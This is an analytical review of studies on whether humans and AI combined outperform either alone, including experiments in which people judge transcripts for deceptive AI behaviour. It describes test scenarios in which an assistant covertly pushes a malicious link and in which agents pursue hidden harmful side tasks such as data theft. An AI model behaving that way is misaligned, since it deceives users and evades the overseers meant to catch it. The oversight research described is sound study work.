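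## Human help in checking a stronger AI

Like a judge in a courtroom, a person who checks an AI's work may notice something that isn't in the AI's data. Such checks are part of AI oversight, the monitoring of AI systems for harmful or deceptive behaviour. What people can contribute is less clear when the AI is right far more often than they are. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) looked for complementarity under these conditions in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*.

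The 1,886 questions came from nine existing sources. Six of these covered reading long stories (QuALITY), facts that people can look up (FACTS Search and SimpleQA), reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench) and expert knowledge (GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam). For the other three, Hidden Agenda, Web of Lies and SHADE-Arena, participants read a transcript of an AI assistant at work and judged whether its behaviour was suspicious. In Hidden Agenda, for example, the assistant poses as a tutor while trying to get the user to click a suspicious link.

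The AI was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model now well behind the frontier. Its answer to each question was the one it gave most often in 20 attempts. The 420 participants were online workers who had experience evaluating AI but were not experts in the subjects. They could search the web and use AI tools, but could not rely on AI alone. The human answer to each question was the majority answer of three people.

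Xu and colleagues dropped SimpleQA from the main analysis because the AI answered 98.3% of its questions correctly. They used 634 of the remaining questions to tune their methods and 952 to test them. On the test questions, the human answer was right 49.9% of the time and the AI's answer 68.9%. The best method for combining them reached 69.3%, and the selection oracle reached 77.8%.

### Why confidence finds so few of the AI's errors

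| Who was right | Questions | AI's average confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 390 | 81% |
| Only the AI | 266 | 77% |
| Only the human | 85 | 65% |
| Neither | 211 | 52% |

The headroom of 8.9 points comes from the 85 questions that only the human got right. Choosing between the human's answer and the AI's can't help with the 211 questions that both got wrong.

Xu and colleagues combined the answers by routing, which means using the human's answer for some questions and the AI's for the rest. The choice depended on confidence. Each party stated how confident it was, and the researchers rescaled these figures to calibrate them. They tried three main rules:

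- Use the human's answer if the AI's confidence is below a threshold.
- Use the human's answer if the AI's confidence is below one threshold and the human's is above another.
- Use the human's answer if the AI's confidence is below a threshold and also no higher than the human's.

Each source had its own thresholds, except the three deception sources, which shared theirs. The second and third rules both reached 69.3%, which is four more correct answers than the AI alone, or 4.7% of the headroom. Three of the four came from FACTS Search and one from GPQA Diamond.

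Routing sent only 9 of the 85 questions in the headroom to the human. The net gain was four correct answers, so routing must also have replaced five correct AI answers with wrong human ones. A split of nine to five could easily be chance (p = 0.42).

The table helps explain why the rules found so few of the questions in the headroom. The AI was least confident about questions that nobody got right, so low confidence mostly identified hard questions rather than ones where the human had an advantage. Even on 122 test questions that the researchers selected because the AI's confidence was low, the AI was right on 46 and the human on 43. The other 76 questions in the headroom stayed with the AI, whose average confidence on them was 70%.

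Better tuning would hardly have helped. Xu and colleagues also found the threshold that worked best on the test questions themselves, which no one could do in practice, and it reached only 69.5%. Adding the human's confidence didn't improve on that. At best, then, using a single threshold on the AI's confidence gained about six questions out of 85.

Confidence was least useful for the deception questions, which made up 19% of the test but 33% of the headroom. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer to these questions, the AI was more confident in the right one only about half the time. Rescaling the confidence figures can't fix this, because it doesn't change how the answers rank.

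Routing among language models captures similarly little of the oracle's advantage. Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, tested eight small models on four sets of questions. The selection oracle beat the best single model by 9.7 to 30.7 points, but the best rule that chose a model from the question alone captured only 7.5% to 14.4% of that gain. The rule was fitted, so a better one might capture more.

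### An agent who knows only the source

Xu and colleagues report enough detail to calculate an informed-agent benchmark for one simple signal, the source of the question. The agent knows how often the human and the AI are right on questions from each source and follows whichever is right more often. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Source | Questions | Human right | AI right | Only human right |
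| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FACTS Search | 180 | 125 | 156 | 11 |
| QuALITY | 180 | 110 | 145 | 16 |
| BIG-Bench | 232 | 69 | 143 | 16 |
| GPQA Diamond | 88 | 39 | 60 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 88 | 11 | 17 | 5 |
| Hidden Agenda | 60 | 50 | 49 | 7 |
| SHADE-Arena | 64 | 27 | 37 | 14 |
| Web of Lies | 60 | 44 | 49 | 7 |
| All | 952 | 475 | 656 | 85 |

The agent follows the human only on Hidden Agenda, which gains it one correct answer, for a total of 657 out of 952 (69.0%). The best routing rules got 660 right. They used separate confidence thresholds for most sources, so confidence added only about three correct answers to what the source alone could provide.

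Even the agent's one-question gain is doubtful. The agent knows from the test results that the human does better on Hidden Agenda, but another 60 questions might favour the AI. A newer model would probably remove the human's advantage anyway. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, got 58 of 60 Hidden Agenda questions right.

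The benchmark would be much higher if the agent could give its own answers. On GPQA Diamond, the correct option was always the first one, so an agent who knew this would get all 88 questions right instead of 60. About two thirds of the SHADE-Arena transcripts count as deceptive, so always answering "suspicious" would score about 67%, compared with the AI's 58%. With both tricks, the agent would reach about 72.6% without reading any of the questions. Neither trick would help anyone oversee a real AI system, which is a good reason to limit the agent to the human's and the AI's answers here.

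Xu and colleagues checked whether always listing the correct answer first on GPQA Diamond had influenced participants. People chose the first option 38% of the time on GPQA Diamond and 21% of the time on other multiple-choice questions. But the 38% is also their accuracy on GPQA Diamond, so the comparison can't distinguish a preference for the first option from knowledge of the answer.

### How much of the headroom guessing could produce

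The coin example at the start showed that a selection oracle gives credit for lucky guesses. This effect is larger when questions have fewer options. If people had answered the yes-or-no questions by flipping coins, they would have been right on about half of the AI's errors. On questions with four options, random guesses would have been right on about a quarter.

| Source | AI's errors | Only human right | Expected from guessing |
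| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SHADE-Arena | 27 | 14 | 13.5 |
| Hidden Agenda | 11 | 7 | 5.5 |
| Web of Lies | 11 | 7 | 5.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 28 | 9 | 7 |
| QuALITY | 35 | 16 | 8.75 |
| Total | 112 | 53 | 40.25 |

If the participants had known nothing about the questions from these five sources and had simply guessed, and had got none of the AI's errors right on the other sources, the oracle's headroom would still have been about 40 questions, or 4.2 points, nearly half of the 8.9. This doesn't mean that half of the 85 right answers were guesses. Lucky guesses are rare on FACTS Search, where people had to write an answer, so its 11 questions are better evidence of human knowledge.

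SHADE-Arena has the most headroom of any source, 21.9 points, and Xu and colleagues see great potential for complementarity there. Yet the participants corrected about as many of the AI's errors as coin flips would have, and they were right on only 42% of these yes-or-no questions. The AI was right on 24 of the 38 questions where they disagreed with it and 13 of the 26 where they agreed, so in this small sample a person's disagreement was no reason to doubt the AI.

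Some of the apparent errors may come from the labels. Each SHADE-Arena agent has an ordinary task and a harmful side task, and Xu and colleagues counted a transcript as innocent if the agent did not complete the side task. An agent that tried and failed counts as innocent, and a participant who noticed the attempt gets no credit. Shi and colleagues found such a transcript in the same source. The AI had called it suspicious, and it did contain the data theft the AI described.

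Measuring the luck directly requires many answers to each question. *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?* (Chen, 2026) used 30 answers per question from each of 11 language models to compare the selection oracle with someone who knows each model's chance of success on each question but must choose a model before it answers. If the models' answers are independent, the oracle's advantage over this person is pure luck. This advantage was 0.4 points on school mathematics, 3.5 on harder mathematics problems and 5.1 on GPQA Diamond.

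Three human answers per question are too few for such a calculation, but an oracle that chooses and scores with the same three answers has the same problem. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) measures a related effect for an oracle that decides how many answers to draw from a small language model for each science question. The oracle's score fell by 2.2 to 2.6 points when it chose with one half of the answers and scored with the other half.

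### Showing people the AI's two best answers

Xu and colleagues also tested whether AI help would make people more useful where the AI was unsure. They selected the questions from each source that the AI was least confident about, and 122 of these were in the test set. A new group of 46 people saw the AI's two most likely answers to these questions, each with a short explanation.

With help, individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, while the AI alone scored 37.7%. Xu and colleagues describe this as surpassing the AI, though the margin is two of 366 human responses. People were right 56 times when the AI was wrong, and wrong 54 times when it was right. By a rough calculation, the 95% margin of error is at least seven percentage points in either direction. By majority vote, people with help got 47 questions right and the AI got 46.

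The result therefore supports the claim that suggestions helped people, but not that people with suggestions beat the AI. The comparison may also favour the people. The AI was allowed to search the web and run code when it wrote the suggestions, and if it lacked these tools when it answered alone, its own score understates the quality of the advice.

A second analysis applies the routing rules to these 122 questions, but its estimates are too far from the raw data to count as evidence of complementarity. In its statistical model, all three combinations of human and AI answers (with no help, with suggestions, and with another form of help described below) beat the AI alone at p < 0.001, and their odds of being right were more than 2.6 times the AI's. Their raw scores were at most 39.7%, against 37.7% for the AI, which makes the odds only about 1.1 times as high. The model also shows practically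 no difference between people alone and the AI alone, although their scores differ by nine points. The analysis of majority votes found no significant differences.

Suggestions raised human accuracy by 17.4 points on questions where the AI's own answer was right (p = 0.006) and by 5.3 points where it was wrong (p = 0.21). Xu and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance, but one significant and one non-significant result don't establish that the two effects differ. The 12-point difference has a p-value of about 0.09, calculated from the published intervals. On the questions the AI got wrong, people also did no worse with suggestions than without them, perhaps because the AI's second suggestion was sometimes correct.

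In the other form of help, subtask delegation, the AI divided each question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about, left the rest to a person, and put together a final answer. This worked fairly well for questions that required looking up several facts, but it got all 17 deception questions wrong. In one Hidden Agenda transcript, a tutor secretly promoting a malicious link had been talking about gardening. The AI produced ten subtasks about weeds, plants and cats, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

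### Newer models

Shi and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, repeated the exercise with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. These models are newer than GPT-5-mini but also behind the frontier. The study had 416 participants and 3,957 safety-related questions from eight sources. The human answer was again the most common answer among three people.

The human answer was right 62.5% of the time, Sonnet's 65.3%, and a selection oracle's 78.0%. The gap between human and AI is much smaller than in the earlier study, but this doesn't show that people are keeping up with AI, because Shi and colleagues selected tasks that these models still found hard. They accepted only sources on which a screening model scored below 70%, and rejected several tests of AI monitoring because models already scored near 100%.

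Only the human was right on 12.7% of the questions and only Sonnet on 15.5%, so using the correct answer whenever either had it would have raised accuracy 12.7 points above Sonnet's. On four of the sources, participants chose between two answers, and flipping a coin would have corrected about as many of Sonnet's errors as they did, or more. These counts are derived from the published percentages and cover the questions in the test set.

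| Source | Sonnet's errors | Only human right | Expected from a coin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attune (which of two replies a user preferred) | 192 | 70 | 96 |
| Liars' Bench (whether a message is deceptive) | 198 | 55 | 99 |
| SafeAgentBench (whether a robot should refuse a task) | 111 | 51 | 55.5 |
| SHADE-Arena | 33 | 17 | 16.5 |

Replacing the participants with coin flips on these four sources would raise the oracle's score on the test set from 79.1% to about 81.4%. Yet the replacement would clearly be a bad choice on SafeAgentBench, where people were right 85% of the time and Sonnet 78%. The coin's many extra mistakes don't lower the oracle's score because the oracle never has to use them.

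Random answers would also have uncorrelated errors and a high oracle score, so neither measure shows how much information people add. This weakens one of the study's main findings, that people provide more complementary judgments than a second model. Shi and colleagues draw that conclusion because pairing either model with people gives a higher oracle score (78.1% to 79.1%) than pairing the two models with each other (74.9%), and because human errors are less correlated with the models' errors.

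Routing again achieved little. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of source, confidence measure, rescaling method and human–AI pairing. Even with the rule that did best on the test questions in each case, the average score was 0.3 points below that of the human or the AI, whichever did better on that source.

This is a demanding comparison, because an agent who knows only a question's source would already follow the better party on that source. Sonnet alone scored 67.0% over all test questions, and following whichever party was more consistent raised this to 67.9%, a statistically significant gain. But that agent would score about 68.1% by following people on SafeAgentBench and Liars' Bench and Sonnet elsewhere. Nearly all of the agent's gain over Sonnet comes from SafeAgentBench, where people rejected many unsafe household tasks that Sonnet would have carried out. Sonnet often gave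 the same wrong answer to these tasks all five times, so the consistency rule left 39 possible human corrections unused.

Gemini scored 83.6% on SafeAgentBench without human help, close to the human score of 84.7%. A team using Sonnet could therefore have gained almost as much on these tasks by switching to Gemini as by asking people.

Help from the AI made people less likely to correct it. When Sonnet was wrong, people without help were right 36.7% of the time, but those who saw up to three of its candidate answers were right only 20.6%. With Gemini and an improved form of subtask delegation, the figure fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. People became more accurate on questions the models got right, so their overall accuracy changed by only −0.8 points with Sonnet and +2.0 points with Gemini.

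These drops are larger and clearer than anything in the earlier study, but they may not be due to the help alone. The groups took part in separate studies, and the records don't show whether the researchers assigned people at random. The models that gave the help also couldn't search the web, while the versions that Shi and colleagues scored could on two of the sources. On one, FACTS Search, seeing the candidate answers reduced human accuracy by 26 points.

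One form of help, subtask delegation, produced complementarity over the whole test set. With it, the majority answer of three people was right 66.5% of the time, compared with 64.6% for people without help and 64.9% for Gemini. The advantage over Gemini is statistically significant, but it required three people for every question, and Sonnet alone scored 67.0%.

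## How the benchmark changes the verdict

Few researchers who study human-AI performance compute an upper bound. Most compare the team with a lower standard, such as the score people reach without help, and changing that standard can be enough to reverse the verdict.

### Better than the human, worse than the AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. It included only experiments that measured the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. Because the experiments used different scales, it converted their results into 370 effect sizes using Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a small correction for sample size.

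| Team compared with | Average g | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Better of human and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |

People usually performed better with AI help than without it, but on average the human-AI teams did worse than the better of the two working alone. Teams outperformed the human alone when the human was better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so these averages mostly describe that arrangement.

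Neither figure shows how well the teams could have done. If the human has no information that the AI lacks, the best possible g against the better party is zero, and any mistake in choosing between their answers makes g negative. The average of −0.23 probably includes both experiments like this and others where a large gain was possible.

Two tasks in the sample show how hard it is to tell these apart. In both, the AI had the same accuracy and people used the same interface.

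| | Fake hotel reviews | Bird pictures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human alone | 55% | 81% |
| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
| Team | 69% | 90% |
| Selection oracle, if errors are independent | 88% | 95% |

By this calculation, the selection oracle would beat the better party by 14 or 15 points on both tasks. Yet the actual teams beat the better party by nine points on the birds and fell four points short of it on the reviews. A review is either genuine or fake, so even if the human guessed at random, the oracle would beat the AI by 13.5 points on that task. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. That may be true, but people who do barely better than chance also have less to contribute.

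The better-alone baseline is slightly too high when the human and the AI are about equally good, because the one that scored higher was probably also luckier. This makes g slightly too low, but it can't explain the losses in experiments where the AI was far ahead. The weighting is also flawed because it reflects variation among participants but not among items, so a result from 15 images can count as much as one from 500.

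In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the numbers. The October 2026 version covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Human-AI teams again did better than the human alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the human and the AI working alone (g = −0.35, or −0.20 without outlying experiments).

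This time, the researchers also accepted experiments that had not measured the AI alone. Only 54 of the 451 experiments had measured it, contributing 171 effect sizes. The other 397 cannot show whether the team achieved complementarity or how much of the headroom it covered. The 54 may also be unusual in other ways, so −0.35 is a less secure figure for generative AI in general than 0.53 is.

### What participants would have needed to know

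A team that scores below the AI alone would have done better to follow the AI every time. But if its members had no way of knowing how good the AI was, it is unfair to say they decided badly. Hullman and colleagues argue that researchers can call a decision flawed only if participants had enough information, at least in principle, to find the best one.

Their survey includes 39 studies that found flaws in people's decisions, all from computing and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2021. These studies did as follows on this test.

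| Enough information to find the best decision? | Studies |
| --- | --- |
| In every condition | 7 |
| In some conditions only | 3 |
| In no condition | 25 |
| Paper too vague to tell | 4 |

In 25 of the 39 studies, the researchers also judged answers by a different rule from the one they had used to pay people. Several carefully designed a payment rule but then reported plain accuracy as though 100% were possible, which implicitly makes the omniscient oracle the standard.

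The counts involve some judgment. In *minimum criteria for studies evaluating human decision making*, a blog post on an earlier draft, Jessica Hullman (2024) gives 6 studies out of 35 instead of 10 out of 39, but most of the studies fail the test by either count.

One of the paper's invented examples shows what can go wrong. Participants decide whether to book each of 20 flights, and lose 50 cents whenever they book a late flight or decline a punctual one. They see the flight's details, the AI's prediction and a figure described as the AI's confidence. They know the AI is right 80% of the time, but not how often flights are late. Those who also see explanations follow more of the AI's wrong predictions, and the researchers conclude that explanations cause over-reliance.

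Hullman and colleagues object that participants can't work out the chance of a delay unless they know that the confidence figure applies to the particular prediction they see. Suppose the AI states 80% confidence for 100 flights and is right about 80 of them. It predicts that 70 will be on time, of which 66 are, and that 30 will be late, of which only 14 are. A participant who sees "late, 80% confidence" has good reason to decline the flight, although 16 of the 30 flights with that prediction are on time. An informed agent who knows these frequencies books the flight. Researchers who count the participant's choice as over-reliance are penalising the participant for believing a figure that the experiment provided.

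Researchers can fix this by stating the chance that this particular prediction is right, or by letting participants study enough past flights with their outcomes. But a well-defined problem can still be useless. In another of the paper's examples, participants see election forecasts and decide whether to vote, while the researchers simulate the result without counting their votes. If voting costs 25 cents and participants understand the rules, the best decision is never to vote, whatever the forecast. The number who vote therefore measures how many misunderstood the task.

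Hullman and colleagues use the rational agent to define the best use of the available information. Without such a definition, they argue, researchers can't say whether people fell short or by how much. They don't expect people to reason like the agent, which is their reply to the common objection that it is the wrong standard because real people are not Bayesian. Anyone who rejects Bayesian decision theory as the standard should defend an alternative with equal rigour. Hullman writes in the blog post that the approach has met resistance, and suspects that some people distrust anything called "rational".

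The reply is convincing about measurement, since an ideal observer is useful in vision research even though no eye matches it. But the reply doesn't show that anyone could close the gap. Part of the gap may come from limits on memory or arithmetic that no change to the interface would remove. The test of "enough information in principle" is also lenient, since a table of past cases can be sufficient for a rational agent even if a person learns very little from it.

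Other researchers deliberately leave the task vague, hoping that participants will bring their real-world goals and knowledge to it. Hullman and colleagues object that people in an experiment have different goals from people who need to catch a flight, and that nobody knows how the resulting mix of goals relates to real behaviour. Researchers can still account for participants' own knowledge by recording their answers before they see any advice and counting those answers among the signals, as Guo and colleagues do.

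The rule is slightly too strict. In the re-arrest experiment, participants often predicted re-arrest after estimating its chance at well below 50%. If they were trying to be right as often as possible, that was a mistake whatever they knew about the offenders, because it contradicted their own estimate. Researchers can also still compare conditions: if people randomly assigned to see the AI score higher than people who don't see it, the AI helped, even if nobody can say who decided well.

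### One data set, nine results

Suppose a person and an AI each answer 100 yes-or-no questions about scanned documents. The correct answer is yes for half of the questions, and each party is as accurate on those questions as on the rest. Some of the documents are handwritten, which anyone can see. Handwriting is the cue in this example, and it matters only when the person and the AI disagree.

| | Questions | AI right | Human right |
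| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same answer, correct | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Same answer, wrong | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Different answers, handwritten | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Different answers, printed | 20 | 17 | 3 |
| All | 100 | 70 | 60 |

The better-alone score is the AI's 70. When the human and the AI disagree, an informed agent who sees both answers and whether the document is handwritten follows the human on handwritten documents and the AI on printed ones, and scores 50 + 7 + 17 = 74. Being free to reject shared answers wouldn't raise this score, because 50 of the 70 shared answers are right. The selection oracle scores 80, and the omniscient oracle 100. Someone who knew only that half of the answers are yes would score 50.

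Suppose the team follows the AI on all the printed disagreements but on only half of the handwritten ones, chosen at random. Its expected score is 50 + 17 + 1.5 + 3.5 = 72, which is 12 points more than the human alone and 2 more than the AI. For each pair of lower and upper standards, the table gives the share of the distance between them that the team covers.

| Starting from | To informed agent (74) | To selection oracle (80) | To omniscient oracle (100) |
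| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No signal (50) | 92% | 73% | 44% |
| Human alone (60) | 86% | 60% | 30% |
| Better party alone (70) | 50% | 20% | 7% |

All nine figures are correct. If the law requires a person to make the decision, the human's 60 is a sensible starting point, because the organisation can't use the AI alone. If it could, it should start from 70. The informed agent's 74 is the relevant upper bound for training people to use what they can already see. The gap between 74 and 80 is the most that any further cue could improve the choice between the two answers.

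As in the loan example, the choice of upper bound also affects what seems to be wrong with the team. Compared with the informed agent, the team's whole shortfall is reliance loss, because no one who follows the AI on 25 of the 30 disagreements can expect to score more than 72 using the visible information. A selection oracle that must also follow the AI on 25 of them scores 75, so compared with the oracle, the team also has a discrimination loss, worth 30% of the headroom. Training could reduce the discrimination loss only if people had a second cue to learn from.

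The informed agent's score is harder to measure than the selection oracle's, because a researcher can count the oracle's 80 directly from the results, but the agent's 74 depends on how reliable the handwriting cue is. With only 7 correct human answers out of 10, the 95% interval for the human's accuracy on such disagreements runs from about 35% to 93%. At the lower end, the cue is worthless and the benchmark is 70. Even the team's advantage over the AI would be hard to confirm, since detecting a two-point gain that comes from overriding the AI on 5% of questions takes roughly 1,000 questions at 80% power.

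If the researcher failed to record the handwriting, the benchmark would be 70, and the team would beat it by two points, much as the traveller who checked the plane did.

### Averages, individuals and single cases

The last example uses one person's score. With many participants, researchers can average the unaided scores and then compare that average with the AI's score, or they can compare each person with the AI first and then average the results. The order can affect whether there is any complementarity.

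Suppose half of the participants score 60 alone and the other half 80, while the AI scores 70. The weaker half adopt the AI's answers, and the stronger half ignore them.

| | Human alone | AI alone | Team | Better party for this group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weaker half | 60 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Stronger half | 80 | 70 | 80 | 80 |
| Average | 70 | 70 | 75 | 75 |

The average team beats both the average human and the AI by five points, yet no team beats the better of its own human and the AI working alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) call the first comparison population-level complementarity and the second individual-level complementarity, and they test for both.

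The 69 participants managed the stock of a clothing item in a classroom game based on sales data from the retailer H&M. In each period, they decided how much to order without knowing future demand, and some orders arrived late or never. Participants were meant to play three rounds, each with a different item and a different kind of help, though some did not finish. In one round, they saw the recommendation of a conventional stock-control algorithm. In another, they also saw a language model's recommendation and its reasons. In the third, the language model placed the orders and participants could only give it occasional guidance.

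The score was profit as a share of what a seller would earn by meeting all demand with no stock left over. People with the algorithm averaged 0.466, and the language model with the algorithm but no human averaged 0.482. People who saw both recommendations and made the final decision averaged 0.534. When the model placed the orders, the average was 0.464. The researchers estimated the gain over the better of the human or the model alone at 0.050, about 10%, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The "human alone" already had the algorithm's help, so the gain comes from adding a language model rather than computer advice in general.

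Measured against a perfect score of 1, the room for improvement was over 0.5, and the team achieved about a tenth of it. But the seller starts with no stock and can't foresee demand, so even a very good player scores well below 1. Baek and colleagues call this maximum very optimistic and use it only to put different items on one scale.

The individual comparison uses the higher of a person's own score and the AI's as the standard. No participant played the same round both with and without the language model, so the researchers compared the distributions of scores in different groups. Suppose 70% of people would score at most 0.5 if they got the better of their own score and the AI's, but only 40% score at most 0.5 with help. Then help must have raised at least 30% of people from 0.5 or less to above 0.5. The researchers used the largest such gap at any score as a lower limit on the share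 of people who gained.

| Item | Average individual gain (95% interval) | Lower limit on share who gained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.048 (0.004 to 0.091) | 60.5% |
| Second | −0.012 (−0.037 to 0.009) | 30.2% |
| Third | 0.022 (−0.034 to 0.074) | 35.9% |

The average gain over the three items is 0.019, less than half of the 0.050 from the first comparison. The gain is statistically significant for only one item. Some of the apparent complementarity therefore came from weaker players relying on the AI and stronger players relying on themselves.

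Baek and colleagues conclude that at least 30% to 60% of people truly gained, and note that the 95% intervals for these lower limits exclude zero. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because each estimate is the largest gap found, so chance pushes it up and it can't fall below zero. By a rough calculation, two groups of about 20 people with the same underlying distribution would typically show a largest gap of 10 to 20 points. The result for the first item is too large to explain this way, but the results for the other two are much less certain.

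One can go further and compare the team with the better party on each type of question, or on each single case, as Ferrario does. Each finer division raises the standard or leaves it unchanged. In the document example, the case-by-case standard is the selection oracle's score of 80. The team falls eight points short of it, and even the informed agent falls six short.

A sensible limit is the performance someone could have arranged in advance. An individual standard is reasonable for a company with records of its employees' past performance, because it can let the stronger ones work alone and give the AI's answers to the rest. The company can also learn from past results which types of question to send to the AI, but it can't know in advance whether the employee or the AI will be right on a single case. The individual standard in the stock game involves a little hindsight too, since a person's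 score in one round is partly luck.

### Complementarity as evidence of reliability

In all of these comparisons, the goal is complementarity. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) argue in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that it should not be a "stand-alone gold standard". They would treat a record of complementarity as evidence that a particular way of working with an AI is reliable.

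They criticize the present role of complementarity for several reasons. The concept lacks a clear theoretical basis. Researchers can establish complementarity only after the correct answers are known, so a doctor can't use it to decide whom to believe about a current patient. It is also purely relative. If a person is right 40% of the time and an AI 45%, a team that is right 48% of the time achieves complementarity but is still usually wrong. An average gain can hide a loss for some group of patients. The usual definition also ignores the size of the gain and what was required to achieve it.

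Their alternative draws on reliabilism, a theory of knowledge in which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gets things right. A patient can then accept a diagnosis from a doctor and an AI if their way of working together is reliable for such diagnoses. The case for reliability is stronger if the pair has outperformed both the doctor alone and the AI alone, the process has been properly validated, and the doctor has had suitable training. Monitoring after each software update also helps, since old results may not apply to a new model.

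On this view, complementarity is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. If an AI never makes mistakes, no team can beat it, but a person who always defers to it is perfectly reliable. Ferrario and colleagues set this case aside as degenerate, but similar cases are becoming common. Xu and colleagues, for example, dropped a set of oversight questions because the AI already answered nearly all of them correctly.

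To account for cost, the paper defines

net gain = Δ − λc

where Δ is the reduction in error compared with the better party, c is the cost of achieving it, and λ is the smallest reduction that an institution would accept per unit of cost. Suppose each of the 100 documents takes a person one minute, and the institution wants at least one fewer error for every 40 minutes of work. The 100 minutes must then prevent 2.5 errors. The team prevents 2 and has a net gain of −0.5, while someone who used the handwriting cue perfectly would prevent 4 and have a net gain of 1.5. The upper bound is useful here because it shows that better training could make the arrangement worthwhile. If the informed agent had scored 72 as well, no amount of training with the same information would have been enough.

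According to the paper, institutions should report and justify their choice of the threshold λ, and hospitals might set it high because staff time is scarce. But a serious medical error usually does more harm than losing an hour of staff time, which is a reason to set it low.

The authors advise regulators against requiring complementarity and designers against optimising for it alone, but they still want researchers to pursue "efficient complementarity", meaning a positive net gain. Their case against a legal requirement is strong, since a company could meet one by pairing a weak AI with weak staff. Their alternative is less developed. The paper lists many signs of reliability and says their weights depend on context, so two assessors could reach different conclusions about the same hospital.

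### The earlier cases side by side

The table lists the assumptions behind the upper bounds in the earlier experiments. The last four rows form two pairs. Within each pair, the data are the same and the agent may give the same answers, but it has different information.

| Case | What the agent knows | Answers it may give | How researchers get the bound | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bus arrivals | The forecast and how often each outcome follows it | Any arrival time | Calculation from the design | 97% of the best possible earnings is 17% to 70% of the forecast's value |
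| Private data | Four times as many extra measurements as participants had | Any interval or probability | Calculation for this better-informed agent | People covered 59% of the distance from the floor |
| Hotel reviews | The review and both answers | Human's or AI's | Counts for each review, then for groups of similar ones | AI alone beat every team, with little headroom |
| Law-school questions | The question and both answers | Human's or AI's | Counts for each question, then for groups of similar ones | Complementarity, with considerable but uncertain headroom left |
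| House prices, with photograph | The true prices | Human's or AI's | Comparison with the outcomes | Teams achieved 24% of the headroom |
| Noisy pictures | The human's label and the AI's probabilities | Any label | Fitted rule, tested on new pictures | Complementarity possible, with at least 3.4 points of headroom |
| Chest X-rays | The radiologist's first estimates and the AI's predictions | Any probability | Fitted model, tested on new patients | The agent's average miss fell by 7.7 points, the radiologists' not at all |
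| Fake videos | All recorded answers and seven coded features | Any probability | Fitted model | Assisted answers held about 30% of the information value, the AI's about 65% |
| Release before trial | Anything the judge may have known | Release or detain | Limits on the missing outcomes | 20% to 32% of judges made mistakes that no private information could justify |
| Beer reviews | Whether the AI was more or less confident than usual | Human's or AI's | Rough calculation from the published accuracies | The team achieved all of the headroom |
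| Beer reviews | Which answer is right | Human's or AI's | Calculation, if errors are independent | The team achieved less than two fifths of it |
| Oversight questions | The source of the question | Human's or AI's | Counts for each source | The best routing rule got three more answers right than the agent |
| Oversight questions | Which answer is right | Human's or AI's | Comparison with the outcomes | The best routing rule achieved 4.7% of the headroom |
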